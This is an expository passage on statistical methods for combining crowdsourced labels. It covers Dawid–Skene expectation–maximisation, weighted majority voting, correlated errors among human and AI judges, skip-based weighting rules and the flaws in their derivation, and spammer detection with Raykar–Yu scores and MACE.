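An organiser can also estimate accuracy from how often annotators agree. Suppose A, B and C all answer the same questions, A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their errors are independent, two annotators with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A little algebra shows that twice the agreement rate minus one equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1). For the three pairs this gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

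(2p_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

and A's accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

A second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% and every label reversed, gives the same agreement rates, so the organiser has to assume that most annotators do better than guessing. The method also requires several people to answer the same questions, so it cannot be used on preference data with only one label per comparison.

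Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model in 1979. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which contains the probability that they give each answer for each true answer. For yes/no questions, the matrix reduces to their accuracy when the truth is yes and their accuracy when it is no. If 80% of the true answers are yes, a spammer who always says yes is right 80% of the time, and a weight based on that overall accuracy would be 1.39. In the Dawid–Skene model, they say yes with probability 1 whether the truth is yes or no, so their "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of 0.

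The usual way to fit the model is expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators:

1. Make a first guess at the labels, usually by simple majority voting.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy by comparing their answers with the current labels.
3. Use those accuracies to calculate the probability of yes for each question.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each question partly as a yes and partly as a no according to its probability. Return to step 3 until the numbers settle.

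The table follows A, B and C through this process, assuming many questions, equal numbers of yes and no, and one accuracy per person.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After three rounds | 88.1% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The first estimates for B and C are too high because each person's own vote helps determine the majority. Later rounds correct this, since a label that won by two votes to one no longer counts as certain.

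No round makes the recorded answers less probable under the model, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best one. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore stress the choice of starting point. They also note that the general model has roughly K² numbers to estimate per annotator for K classes, which is a lot for someone who has answered only 20 questions.

### Iterative weighted majority voting

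*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) gives a simpler procedure. It takes a simple majority vote, estimates each annotator's accuracy p̂ as their rate of agreement with the result, and votes again with weights of 2p̂ − 1, or Lp̂ − 1 when there are L classes. It then re-estimates the accuracies from the new labels and repeats the vote until the labels stop changing. Unlike expectation–maximisation, it treats each label as certain in every round. For A, B and C above, the new weights are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.54. Any two annotators still outvote the third, so the procedure stops with the inflated accuracies in the table's first row. The labels are still as good as possible, because the correct log-odds weights would also let B and C narrowly outvote A.

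Li and Yu chose linear weights because they minimise an upper bound on the error. If everyone answers every yes/no question and annotator i has weight v_i, the average error is at most e^(−t²/2), where

t = Σ v_i(2p_i − 1) / √(Σ v_i²),

provided t is not negative. Setting v_i proportional to 2p_i − 1 makes t as large as possible. For Abramowitz and Mattei's group of five, the bound is 63% with these weights and 72% with equal ones. The actual errors are 10% and 18%, so the bound ranks the two rules correctly but greatly exaggerates both errors.

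That calculation uses the true accuracies. Li and Yu also prove an error bound for one round of their procedure with estimated accuracies, which is harder to prove because the same answers determine both the weights and the labels. The bound applies only if the average accuracy is above about 68% with 20 annotators, or about 94% with five. With 20 annotators at 75% and 1,000 questions, it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 84%, although a simple majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The bound also gets worse once the number of annotators exceeds roughly the square root of the number of questions. This is probably a weakness of the proof, since the procedure stayed close to the best possible rule in their simulations as they varied the number of annotators.

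When Li and Yu simulated data that followed the model, their procedure was as accurate as expectation–maximisation and much faster. They also tested it on four real datasets. In the hardest yes/no task, 17 annotators judged whether people in 159 photographs were smiling genuinely, with an average accuracy of 65%. Li and Yu's method made the fewest errors once enough labels were available, and expectation–maximisation did worse than simple majority voting. They explain that some annotators were good at one set of images and bad at the rest, while others showed the opposite pattern. A model with fixed accuracies cannot represent this. On a five-class task, rating the relevance of web search results, their method beat both alternatives by at least four percentage points.

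### Comparisons on real data

Dawid and Skene's method usually does better than it did on the smiles. Ibrahim and colleagues give these error rates for three datasets labelled on Amazon Mechanical Turk:

| Task | Questions | Annotators | Simple majority | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of documents to a search | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Telling apart two species of blue bird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
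| Whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

More sophisticated methods can do far worse than simple majority voting. In the same comparison, an algorithm that passes messages between annotators and questions got 52% of the document labels and 40% of the sentence labels wrong. The bird task also shows how far real crowds can be from the independence assumption, because the majority of 39 people with independent errors and an average accuracy well above one half would almost never be wrong.

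The newest comparison, *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026), accounts for question difficulty by applying models from educational testing to six crowdsourced datasets with expert labels. In the simplest model, an annotator's log-odds of being right equal their ability minus the question's difficulty. A harder question therefore lowers every weight by the same amount, which increases the relative influence of the best annotators. For example, if two annotators have weights of 2.20 and 0.41, the stronger counts for about five of the weaker, but subtracting 0.30 from both weights raises that ratio to about 17. GLAD, an older model, instead multiplies all the weights on a question by the same factor. If yes and no are equally likely, this changes how confident the organiser should be but not which side wins, except through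 its effect on the estimated abilities.

Wullschleger and colleagues found that their models performed more consistently across datasets than most of the alternatives, though they were not always the best on a particular dataset. On most datasets, the models' estimates of ability and difficulty were close to those they produced when given the true labels. The researchers also trained classifiers directly on the individual answers. Some of these beat classifiers trained on majority labels, but no method significantly improved both the classifiers' accuracy (measured by the F1 score) and the reliability of their stated confidence.

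An organiser with a few hundred expert labels should therefore compare simple majority voting with at least one weighted alternative on the questions the experts labelled before choosing a method.

### When errors are correlated

All the weights so far assume that errors are independent. Suppose three annotators copy their answers from the same website, which is right 75% of the time, and two others work alone and are right 80% of the time. Control questions give the copiers a weight of 1.10 each and the others 1.39 each. The copiers' total weight is 3.30 and the others' is 2.77, so the copiers always decide the label, which is right 75% of the time. Counting the three copied answers as one vote would raise this to 88%. The formula also overstates the chance of yes when the copiers say yes and the other two say no, giving 63% when the true chance is 16%.

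Estimating accuracy from agreement makes the problem worse. The copiers are always the majority, so their estimated accuracy is 100%, while the independent annotators agree with them only 65% of the time. Further rounds of expectation–maximisation do not correct this, because the model already fits the copiers' answers perfectly. Control questions would show that the copiers are right only 75% of the time. Their agreement on every question would then reveal the copying, because two independent annotators with 75% accuracy should agree on only 62.5% of the questions.

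If the organiser can identify such groups, one remedy is to combine each group's answers and then treat the group as a single annotator. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method that finds the groups from correlations between answers. It beat the ordinary Dawid–Skene method in a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups.

Less obvious forms of dependence are common among AI judges, which organisers increasingly use alongside people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that these judges share training data and often belong to the same model family. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine of them provided about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as two votes when r is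 about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would count as only 2.3.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that methods which assume the judges are independent can choose the less probable label even when every judge's accuracy is known exactly. If a hidden factor affects all the judges, these methods remain less accurate than the best rule no matter how many judges are added. Their alternative includes terms for how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree, and it did better than the older methods on three real datasets.

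Such corrections do not always help. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tested many ways of combining AI systems' answers on four benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a simple majority was right 62.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene did significantly worse. Versions of the paper's own method that allow for correlated errors reached 71% to 75%. But on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, no method beat the simple majority, and Dawid–Skene was significantly worse.

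Judges can agree because a label is right or because they share a bias, and their answers alone may not show which. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI systems, tracks the probability of each explanation as new judgements arrive. The most direct way to tell the two apart is to use a judgement from someone outside the group or a question with a known answer.

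## Weights for anonymous annotators, based on how many questions they skip

An organiser needs enough data about an annotator to estimate that person's accuracy. Ding and Zhou point out that many annotators complete too few tasks for this, although averages over the whole crowd are easier to estimate. Someone who answers two questions, skips a third and never comes back leaves little evidence of skill, except perhaps the skip. Li and colleagues proposed weights that use skips as evidence.

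### The rule and its spammer version

Li and colleagues weight each definitive answer by μ^(−n), where n is the number of definitive answers the annotator gives. When μ is 0.75, the weight is 1.33 for someone who answered one question, 1.78 for two and 2.37 for three. They argue that people who answer more questions are probably better at the task. The organiser needs only an estimate of μ, from control questions or from agreement with a simple majority, and no information about individuals.

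The rule gives most influence to people who answer everything, and a spammer who earns money for each answer will do exactly that. Li and Varshney therefore changed the weight to

1 / [(W − S)μ^n + S_all/(2^N(1 − m)^N)],

where the second term applies only to annotators who answered all N questions. Spammers who skip everything contribute no answers, so their weight doesn't matter.

In Li and Varshney's main example, 50 annotators are each given three questions, and the crowd includes seven spammers who answer everything and seven who skip everything. If m is 0.5 and μ is 0.75, the weights for one, two and three answers are in the ratio 1.33 to 1.78 to 1.62. The second term reduces the weight for three answers from 2.37 to 1.62, which is still more than the 1.33 for one answer.

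### The derivation

Both formulas come from counting support for whole classes. An annotator who gives n definitive answers is consistent with 2^(N−n) of the 2^N possible classes, and the annotator's weight goes to each of these. For example, the Italian who hears voicing but skips aspiration supports both *g* and *gh*.

The correct class receives this weight only if all n answers are right, which has probability μ^n. The probability that an honest annotator answers exactly n questions is

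P(n) = C(N, n) × (1 − m)^n × m^(N−n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n questions out of N. If w(n) is the weight for n answers, an honest annotator contributes on average

- Σ P(n) w(n) μ^n to the correct class, and
- Σ P(n) w(n) 2^(N−n) to all the classes together.

Li and colleagues want to make the first sum as large as possible while keeping the second constant. Li and Varshney state the same aim in their conference slides. Both papers then turn to the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which in this case says that an average cannot exceed the square root of the average square:

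Σ P(n) w(n) μ^n ≤ √( Σ P(n) [w(n) μ^n]² ).

The two sides are equal only if w(n)μ^n is the same for every n. The papers treat this as the condition for the maximum, which gives w(n) = μ^(−n), up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the vote.

For the spammer version, Li and Varshney add the spammers who guess all N answers correctly, of whom there are S_all/2^N on average. They then divide by (1 − m)^N, the chance that an honest annotator answers everything, to put these spammers in the same form as the honest annotators. The inequality then gives the longer formula.

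### The published simulations

Li and Varshney simulated the crowd of 50 with three ordinary questions and three control questions. They drew honest annotators' skip probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and their accuracies uniformly between a lower limit and 1. Raising that limit raised μ from 0.5 to 1. They compared the spammer formula, the μ^(−n) rule, and simple majority voting in which everyone had to answer every question. At μ = 0.5 all three did equally badly, since every answer was a guess. At higher μ, the spammer formula did best and simple majority voting did worst.

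In a second simulation, Li and Varshney held μ at 0.75 and varied the number of spammers, half of whom answered everything. The spammer formula again performed best. The μ^(−n) rule did better than forced voting when there were few spammers but worse when there were many, because the spammers who answered everything had the largest weight in the crowd.

Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fourth method, which discards everyone who answered all the questions and applies μ^(−n) to the rest. With seven spammers of each kind, it did about as well as applying μ^(−n) to the whole crowd, and the spammer formula still did best. Two errors make their figures hard to reproduce. They draw skip probabilities uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 but give the average as 0.6 instead of 0.5. Their formula for large crowds also counts honest annotators who answer everything twice. For the crowd of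 50 with m = 0.5 and μ = 0.75, the spammer weights produce a correct label 96% of the time under the printed formula and 91% under the corrected one.

None of these simulations included simple majority voting with skips allowed, which counts the definitive answers equally and ignores the skips. Li and colleagues also used forced voting as their only baseline in 2016. The weighted methods therefore had two advantages over the unweighted one, the skip option and the weights, and the simulations can't show how much each one contributed. Li and Varshney explain that they left out other weighted methods because those require information about individual annotators, but simple majority voting with skips doesn't require any.

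### What is wrong with the derivation

The problem that the papers set themselves has a simple solution, and it isn't μ^(−n). Both sums are linear in the weights. The best choice is therefore to give all the weight to whichever group sends the largest share of its weight to the correct class. For annotators with n answers, that share is μ^n/2^(N−n). With three questions and μ = 0.75, it is

| Questions answered | Share of weight that reaches the correct class |
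|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 18.8% |
| 2 | 28.1% |
| 3 | 42.2% |

If weights can't be negative, the solution for an honest crowd is to count only the people who answered every question, which puts 42.2% of the weight on the correct class. The μ^(−n) rule puts only 21.6% there when m is 0.5. If seven of the 50 annotators are spammers who answer everything, counting only full answer sets puts 24.1% of the weight on the correct class. The solution is then to count only people who answered exactly two questions, and the spammer formula also fails to match the solution.

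The Cauchy–Schwarz step fails because the right side of the inequality also contains the weights, and a bound shows where a maximum lies only if it stays fixed while the weights vary. Equality between the two sides means only that w(n)μ^n is constant, that is, every annotator makes the same average contribution to the correct class, however many questions they answered.

This is why the weights grow with n. A long set of answers is less likely to be entirely right than a short one, so the rule gives it more weight to compensate. The derivation doesn't assume that people who answer more questions know more. Li and colleagues add that interpretation afterwards. If the weights measured knowledge, they should be equal when all the answers are guesses, but at μ = 0.5, someone who answered three questions has four times the weight of someone who answered one.

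Using the correct solution to the stated problem would also be a mistake. In a crowd of 50 honest annotators with m = 0.5 and μ = 0.75, only about six answer all three questions. Counting them alone gives the right label about 72% of the time, compared with 99% when every definitive answer counts equally. The share of weight on the correct class is a poor target because it ignores how much the total varies by chance, which is a lot when a few people decide the result.

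### Equal weights are best for honest annotators

In Li and colleagues' model, a definitive answer is right with probability μ regardless of how many other questions the annotator answered. If the organiser knows only n about each annotator, every definitive answer therefore has the same log-odds weight, log(μ/(1 − μ)), and the best rule is simple majority voting over those answers.

The 2016 paper's own formula for large crowds leads to the same conclusion. In that formula, the probability of a correct label rises with

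f = (1 − m)(2μ − 1)² g^(N−1), where g = (1 − (1 − μ)m)² / (1 − (1 − μ²)m).

Only g depends on the choice of weights, and equal weights would make it 1. Under the μ^(−n) rule, each additional question an annotator skips multiplies their weight by μ. The numerator of g is the square of the average of this factor (μ with probability m, otherwise 1), and the denominator is the average of its square. The numerator can't exceed the denominator, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that is used incorrectly in the derivation, so g is at most 1. It is below 1 whenever annotators skip some but not all questions and sometimes make mistakes.

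The loss is usually small. With m = 0.5 and μ = 0.75, g is 0.98. For three questions, 50 annotators under the μ^(−n) rule do about as well as 48 with equal weights, and for ten questions, they do as well as 41.

The formula also shows where the large improvements in the 2016 simulations came from. Suppose 20 honest annotators skip half of three questions and are right on 80% of the rest. The label is right about 78% of the time with forced voting, 94.3% with skips and μ^(−n) weights, and 94.7% with skips and equal weights. (Li and colleagues' printed formula for forced voting contains W²(2l − 1), where l is the average accuracy of a forced answer. It should be W(2l − 1)².)

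*Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* contains an accidental test of this. In an example with five questions and a true μ of 0.8, an organiser who wrongly estimates μ as 0.5 gets the right label 80% of the time instead of 89%. The paper attributes the drop to the bad estimate, but an estimate of 0.5 also makes the weights much more unequal, since a full set of answers counts 16 times as much as a single answer instead of 2.4 times. Assuming 20 annotators who skip half the questions, the large-crowd formula gives 77% for an estimate of 0.5 and 90% for the true value, close to the reported figures. An estimate of 1, which is much too high but makes all the weights equal, gives 91%.

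Li and colleagues make a sign error in the derivative of g when they differentiate f with respect to m. The error leads them to conclude that more skipping can improve the labels when m is below 1/(1 + μ), even if μ stays the same. They explain that the weights extract information from the unanswered questions. With the sign corrected, more skipping always lowers f in that range. It can raise f only when m is above 1/(1 + μ) and there are many questions (more than 100 if μ is 0.75). Even then, it helps only because the weights become less unequal. With equal weights, losing answers of the same quality always does harm.

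### Six rules compared on a crowd with spammers

The argument changes when some annotators are spammers, because n then gives some information about who they are. Li and Varshney assume that a spammer answers either every question or none, so an annotator who answered only some of the questions can't be a spammer, but one who answered all of them may be. The best rule should therefore give less weight to annotators who answered every question.

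None of the papers compares all the obvious rules, so the figures below come from a new calculation. It uses Li and Varshney's crowd of 36 honest annotators, seven spammers who answer everything and seven spammers who skip everything, with three questions and μ = 0.75.

For example, with equal weights and m = 0.5, an honest annotator adds 1 to the correct side's lead with probability 0.375, subtracts 1 with probability 0.125, and otherwise adds nothing. This contribution has an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.4375. The 36 honest annotators contribute a total average of 9 and a variance of 15.75, and the seven guessers add 7 to the variance. The average lead is therefore 9/√22.75 = 1.89 standard deviations above zero. Treating the lead as normally distributed gives a 97.0% chance of a correct answer to one question, and 0.970³ = 91% for all three. The normal approximation slightly overstates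 the chances, by up to about one percentage point in the first column.

| Rule | Everyone skips half | Half overall, but some skip much more than others | Everyone skips 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers, equal weights | 74% | 74% | 98% |
| Skips allowed, μ^(−n) | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Skips allowed, spammer formula | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| Skips allowed, equal weights | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| Full sets dropped, equal weights for the rest | 92% | 83% | 67% |
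| Log-odds weights based on n | 94% | 93% | 99% |

In the first column, the spammer formula improves on the published baseline by 17 percentage points. Equal weighting with skips does too, so the whole gain comes from allowing skips. Part of the gain arises because all 14 spammers have to guess when nobody may skip. If the seven who would have skipped everything dropped out instead of guessing, forced voting would be right 78% of the time, still far below the rules that allow skips.

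The log-odds weights in the last row come from a short calculation. One honest annotator in eight answers all three questions, which makes 4.5 of the 36 on average. With the seven spammers, that is 11.5 full sets, and the accuracy of the answers in them is

(4.5 × 0.75 + 7 × 0.5)/11.5 = 59.8%.

The log-odds weight is 0.40 for answers from annotators who answered every question and 1.10 for all other answers, so the former should count 0.36 times as much as the latter. The spammer formula instead gives them more weight than an answer from someone who answered only one question, although that person is right 75% of the time.

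The formula gives full sets of answers too much weight because its second term depends on the number of spammers who guess everything right, which halves with each extra question. Suppose there are ten questions and honest annotators skip 8% of them. The second term then raises the denominator by less than 1%, so the seven spammers hardly affect the weights, even though they supply about 7 of the 23 full sets. Answers from full sets are right only 67% of the time, and their log-odds weight is about two thirds of the weight for answers from incomplete sets.

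The second column assumes that each honest annotator has a personal skip rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average skip rate is still 50%, but a quarter of honest annotators now answer all three questions. The spammer formula estimates this share as (1 − m)^N, or one eighth. Dropping all full sets now discards twice as many honest ones, and accuracy falls from 92% to 83%.

The third column is closer to how often people skip in practice. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), Totakura, Singh and colleagues hired annotators on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections into topics or genres. Nine or ten people labelled each collection and were told to enter zero if unsure. On average they skipped 3.4% of the news articles, 7.9% of the consumer complaints and 3.0% of the film plots.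 When skipping is this rare, most honest annotators answer everything. With 50 annotators, all the rules that keep their answers do about equally well, while dropping full sets does far worse.

### When the number of skips reflects accuracy

Li and colleagues could reply that their model leaves out the reason for the rule. In a real crowd, people who know more may both skip fewer questions and make fewer mistakes. The number of answers a person gives would then be evidence of their accuracy, and equal weights would not use that evidence.

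Whether annotators who skip fewer questions should get a larger weight depends on why they skip fewer. Suppose half the annotators know the subject well, answer 80% of the questions and are right on 90% of those. The other half answer 30% and are right on 60% of those. Someone who answers all three questions probably belongs to the first half, so a larger weight is justified.

But people can also differ in caution. Suppose everyone knows the same amount, with confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100% as in the earlier example. Half of them answer everything and are right 75% of the time. The others apply the 75% threshold, so they skip half the questions and are right on 87.5% of the rest. In this crowd, the people who answer fewer questions are more accurate, but μ^(−n) gives their votes less weight.

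| | Annotators differ in knowledge | Annotators differ in caution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people who answered one of three | 65% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy of people who answered two | 80% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy of people who answered all three | 88% | 76% |
| 100 annotators with μ^(−n) weights are worth | 108 with equal weights | 94 with equal weights |
| 100 annotators with log-odds weights based on n are worth | 108 with equal weights | 103 with equal weights |

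The μ^(−n) rule does almost as well as the log-odds weights in the first crowd. But the organiser can't tell from the formula which kind of crowd they have, because two crowds with the same μ get the same weights, even if skipping is a sign of ignorance in one and of care in the other.

Some evidence suggests that people who do more work are slightly better at it. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 145 people passed a qualification test and then marked disease names in summaries of medical papers. Their average F score, which combines the share of disease names they found with the share of their marks that were correct, was 0.764. The 23 people who completed over 100 summaries averaged 0.791. The study describes the relationship as weak, and better annotators may stay longer because they enjoy the work more. The comparison is also based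 on how long people chose to stay, not how many questions they skipped.

The Upwork data suggest that skip rates don't reflect most of the differences in accuracy between annotators. For film plots, average accuracy was 56.5%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across annotators, yet the average skip rate was only 3%, so annotators who were often wrong still answered most questions. The consumer complaints had the highest skip rate and also the highest accuracy (79%), although a comparison of three tasks with different annotators is weak evidence.

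Skips also depend on the question. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, analysed the same consumer complaints. Individual annotators answered between about 75% and 97% of them. Across all annotators, the response rate fell from 97.2% on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a statistical classifier to 82.7% on the hardest tenth. Shah and Zhou had expected skips to follow difficulty and suggested using them to decide which questions should go to an expert. If annotators receive different questions, those with harder batches will skip more for that reason alone, and a weight based on n will understate their skill. The comparison is fairer when everyone receives the same questions.

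### Measuring accuracy by skip count

Instead of assuming a relationship between skips and accuracy, the organiser can measure it with the control questions that the published methods already use to estimate μ:

1. Mix G control questions at random among the N ordinary ones.
2. Group the annotators by how many of the N + G questions they answered, and merge groups that contain few people.
3. In each group, pool everyone's answers to the control questions and count the right and wrong ones.
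4. Give every answer from that group the weight log((right + 1)/(wrong + 1)), where the added ones are the smoothing described in the previous section.

People who skip less will get a larger weight if they are more accurate, and a smaller one if they are merely less cautious. Spammers need no separate formula, because spammers who answer every question lower the measured accuracy of their group. The organiser doesn't have to estimate m, S or S_all.

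Step 2 counts the control questions along with the ordinary ones because grouping people only by their answers to the ordinary questions would bias the measured accuracy. In Li and Varshney's crowd, an honest person who answered all three ordinary questions would still skip half of the control questions, while a spammer would answer them all. Spammers would then supply too many of the group's control answers, and the group's measured accuracy would be 56% instead of the true 60%. Grouping by the total removes this bias because the control questions are a random selection of all the questions the person saw.

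Counting skips over more questions also separates spammers from honest annotators better. If honest annotators skip half the questions at random, one in eight answers all three questions, but only one in 64 answers all six. In the first column of the six-rule table, giving no weight to people who answered all six questions would raise accuracy to about 96%. This advantage mostly disappears when honest annotators rarely skip. At a skip rate of 8%, 61% of them answer all six.

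The main difficulty is having too little data. If the organiser divides fifty annotators into four groups and gives each annotator three control questions, each group supplies only about 10 to 25 control answers. With 20 answers and a true accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points, which is too wide to tell most groups apart. With 400 answers, it is about 4 points. The organiser should therefore pool results over many tasks of the same kind, which is possible even when no annotator stays for long.

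Equal weights are safer until the groups differ by clearly more than their margins of error. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014), which gives methods for calculating such margins, found that weighting could cut the error rate of a crowd with several bad annotators from about 2% to 1%, but helped little when most annotators were equally good.

When annotators stay, the organiser can measure each person's accuracy directly. Totakura and colleagues compared every annotator with the correct labels on 500 texts, which is enough to estimate an accuracy of 75% to within about 4 percentage points. A log-odds weight based on that estimate is better than one based on skips, because it can distinguish between people who skipped equally often.

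## Finding spammers and deciding what to do with their answers

Li and Varshney's spammer weight requires an estimate of S_all, the number of spammers who answer every question. An organiser can estimate it without identifying the spammers, but removing people or weighting them individually requires evidence about each person.

### Counting spammers without naming them

Geng and colleagues count the annotators who answered everything, including the control questions, and those who answered nothing. They then use maximum likelihood, choosing the values of S_all and S_skip that make these counts most probable. Suppose 50 annotators each receive six questions, honest annotators have a 50% chance of skipping each question, and eight people answer all six. Only one honest annotator in 64 would answer all six, so we would expect fewer than one in this crowd. The method therefore classes all eight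 as spammers.

Geng and colleagues tested this on simulated crowds of 50, with one to 25 spammers who answered everything and one to 19 who skipped everything. In their table, 51 of the 130 pairs of estimates are exact and a dozen contain an error of two or three, although they report that most pairs were exact and that no error exceeded one. The estimate of S_all is sometimes too high but never too low, as expected, because the method occasionally counts a diligent annotator as a spammer. Errors this small hardly change the weights.

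The errors are much larger when people differ in how often they skip. If every honest annotator has an independent 50% chance of skipping each question, 1.6% of them answer all six. If each has a personal skip rate, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 50%, but one in seven (14%) answers all six and another one in seven skips all six. In a crowd of 50 honest people, about seven would answer everything and seven would answer nothing. The method would count them as seven spammers of each kind, which is the crowd that Li and Varshney assumed in their main example.

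Low skip rates cause a different error, in which honest annotators are counted as spammers. Geng and colleagues estimate m after excluding everyone who answered everything or nothing. If 50 honest annotators each skip 8% of the questions, about 30 of them answer all six. The other 20 skipped at least one question each, so their average skip rate is 20%. At that rate only a quarter of honest annotators would answer everything, so the method estimates that about 24 of the 30 are spammers.

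Li and colleagues avoid this second error by estimating m and the share of spammers together. In simulation, their estimates of that share were still slightly high, for example 26% when the true share was 20%. Their method also assumes that everyone skips at the same average rate, so it too will count diligent workers as spammers.

Overcounting spammers may do little harm to the labels. In Li and Varshney's crowd with personal skip rates, the method would find about 12 rather than seven spammers who answer everything. This reduces the weight for a full set of three answers from 1.62 to 1.13, compared with 1.33 for someone who answered only one question. The spammer formula gives full sets too much weight anyway, so the two errors partly cancel. The inflated count matters more if the organiser uses it to decide whose answers to discard.

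### Keeping, down-weighting or dropping full sets

Li and colleagues compare two strategies for handling annotators who answer every question, and give a rule for switching between them. The oblivious strategy keeps these annotators' answers and applies the μ^(−n) weights as if nobody were a spammer, while the expurgation strategy drops every complete set of answers, including those from honest people.

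The rule compares the share of total weight that reaches the correct class when full sets are kept and when they are dropped. With three questions, m = 0.5 and μ = 0.75, dropping them gives 19.9%, regardless of the number of spammers. Keeping them gives 21.6% if there are no spammers, and less as the share of spammers grows. The two strategies are equal when spammers make up 31% of the crowd, so the organiser should keep full sets below that share and drop them above it. In a simulation with 15 annotators, Li and colleagues estimated a threshold of about 34%, close to where the accuracy of the two strategies actually crossed.

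That agreement is partly luck. The share of weight on the correct class leaves out chance variation, as shown in the previous section, and the rule gives a threshold of 31% whether or not skip rates differ from person to person. For the same m and μ, calculating accuracy directly gives a threshold of about 8% if everyone skips each question with the same probability. The threshold is about 25% if people's skip rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because dropping full sets then discards twice as many honest ones.

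Geng and colleagues also compared dropping full sets with keeping them, but they contradict themselves when describing one graph. They write that dropping full sets works better when there are few spammers, then explain why it should work better when there are many. The explanation is right, and another of their simulations is consistent with it. With seven spammers of each kind, dropping full sets did better than keeping them in small crowds and worse in large ones, where spammers were a smaller share.

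Instead of either keeping or dropping full sets of answers, an organiser can give them a smaller weight, as the log-odds weights in the previous section do. Suppose five of 15 annotators are spammers who guess every answer, and μ is 0.75. Answers from full sets should then count about 0.18 times as much as other answers if one honest annotator in eight answers all three questions, and 0.31 times as much if one in four does. Keeping and dropping are each equivalent to using a particular weight, so neither can do better than the correct weight. The organiser can estimate that weight from control questions.

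### Scoring individual annotators

Like the Dawid–Skene model, Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, use two rates for each annotator instead of one overall accuracy. Let a be the share of true "yes" questions on which the annotator says yes, and b the share of true "no" questions on which they say no. The spammer score is

(a + b − 1)².

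Someone whose answers do not depend on the question says yes equally often in both cases, so a = 1 − b and the score is zero. A perfect annotator scores 1. The table assumes that 80% of the true answers are yes.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time, whatever the truth | 75% | 0.25 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always says yes | 80% | 0 |
| Confuses the two buttons, right 10% of the time | 10% | 0.64 |

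The last annotator scores well because the organiser could reverse their answers, as a negative log-odds weight does.

The score is noisy when there are few questions. With ten questions whose true answer is "yes" and ten whose true answer is "no", a random guesser's measured score averages 0.05, the true score of someone who is right 61% of the time. A person who always gives the same answer scores exactly zero on any number of questions, as long as both true answers occur.

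Raykar and Yu build the score into a version of expectation–maximisation. Their algorithm starts by assuming that each annotator is probably a spammer, and it adjusts the strength of this assumption separately for each person. The assumption weakens for people whose answers look informative and strengthens for the rest. When its strength passes a cut-off for some annotators, the algorithm removes them and re-estimates the labels without their answers. In a simulation with five good annotators, up to 100 spammers and 100 questions, the algorithm found almost 90% of the spammers, while ordinary expectation–maximisation found about 40%.

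The comparison overstates the new algorithm's advantage. For the ordinary method, Raykar and Yu counted someone as a spammer only if the estimate of a + b − 1 was within 0.05 of zero. With 50 questions of each kind, a random guesser's estimate would fall in that range only 38% of the time, even if the organiser knew all the true labels. A wider range would have caught more spammers, but also more weak annotators. The new algorithm's labels were only slightly better, mainly when spammers made up over 70% of the crowd, and this improvement disappeared with more questions.

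MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a widely used alternative. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) assumes that, with probability θ, an annotator knows the true answer to a question and reports it. Otherwise, the annotator picks an answer from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the question. This distribution can describe someone who flips a coin or always says no. The program estimates each annotator's θ and distribution together with the true answers, using expectation–maximisation or a related method.

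For yes/no questions, θ is the quantity that Raykar and Yu square. If an annotator who is not reporting the truth says yes with probability y, then a = θ + (1 − θ)y and b = θ + (1 − θ)(1 − y), so a + b − 1 = θ. An honest annotator who is right 75% of the time therefore has θ = 0.5. Under the model, this person is spamming on half the questions, so a low θ may mean limited skill rather than a lack of effort. Since θ cannot be negative, MACE also cannot represent someone who mixes up the yes and no buttons.

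A simpler approach is to score annotators by how often they agree with others. Hovy and colleagues compared this approach with MACE on three language tasks that had expert labels. They measured the correlation between each method's scores and the annotators' true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Score | Whether one sentence follows from another | Order of events | Meaning of a word |
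|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE, basic version | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
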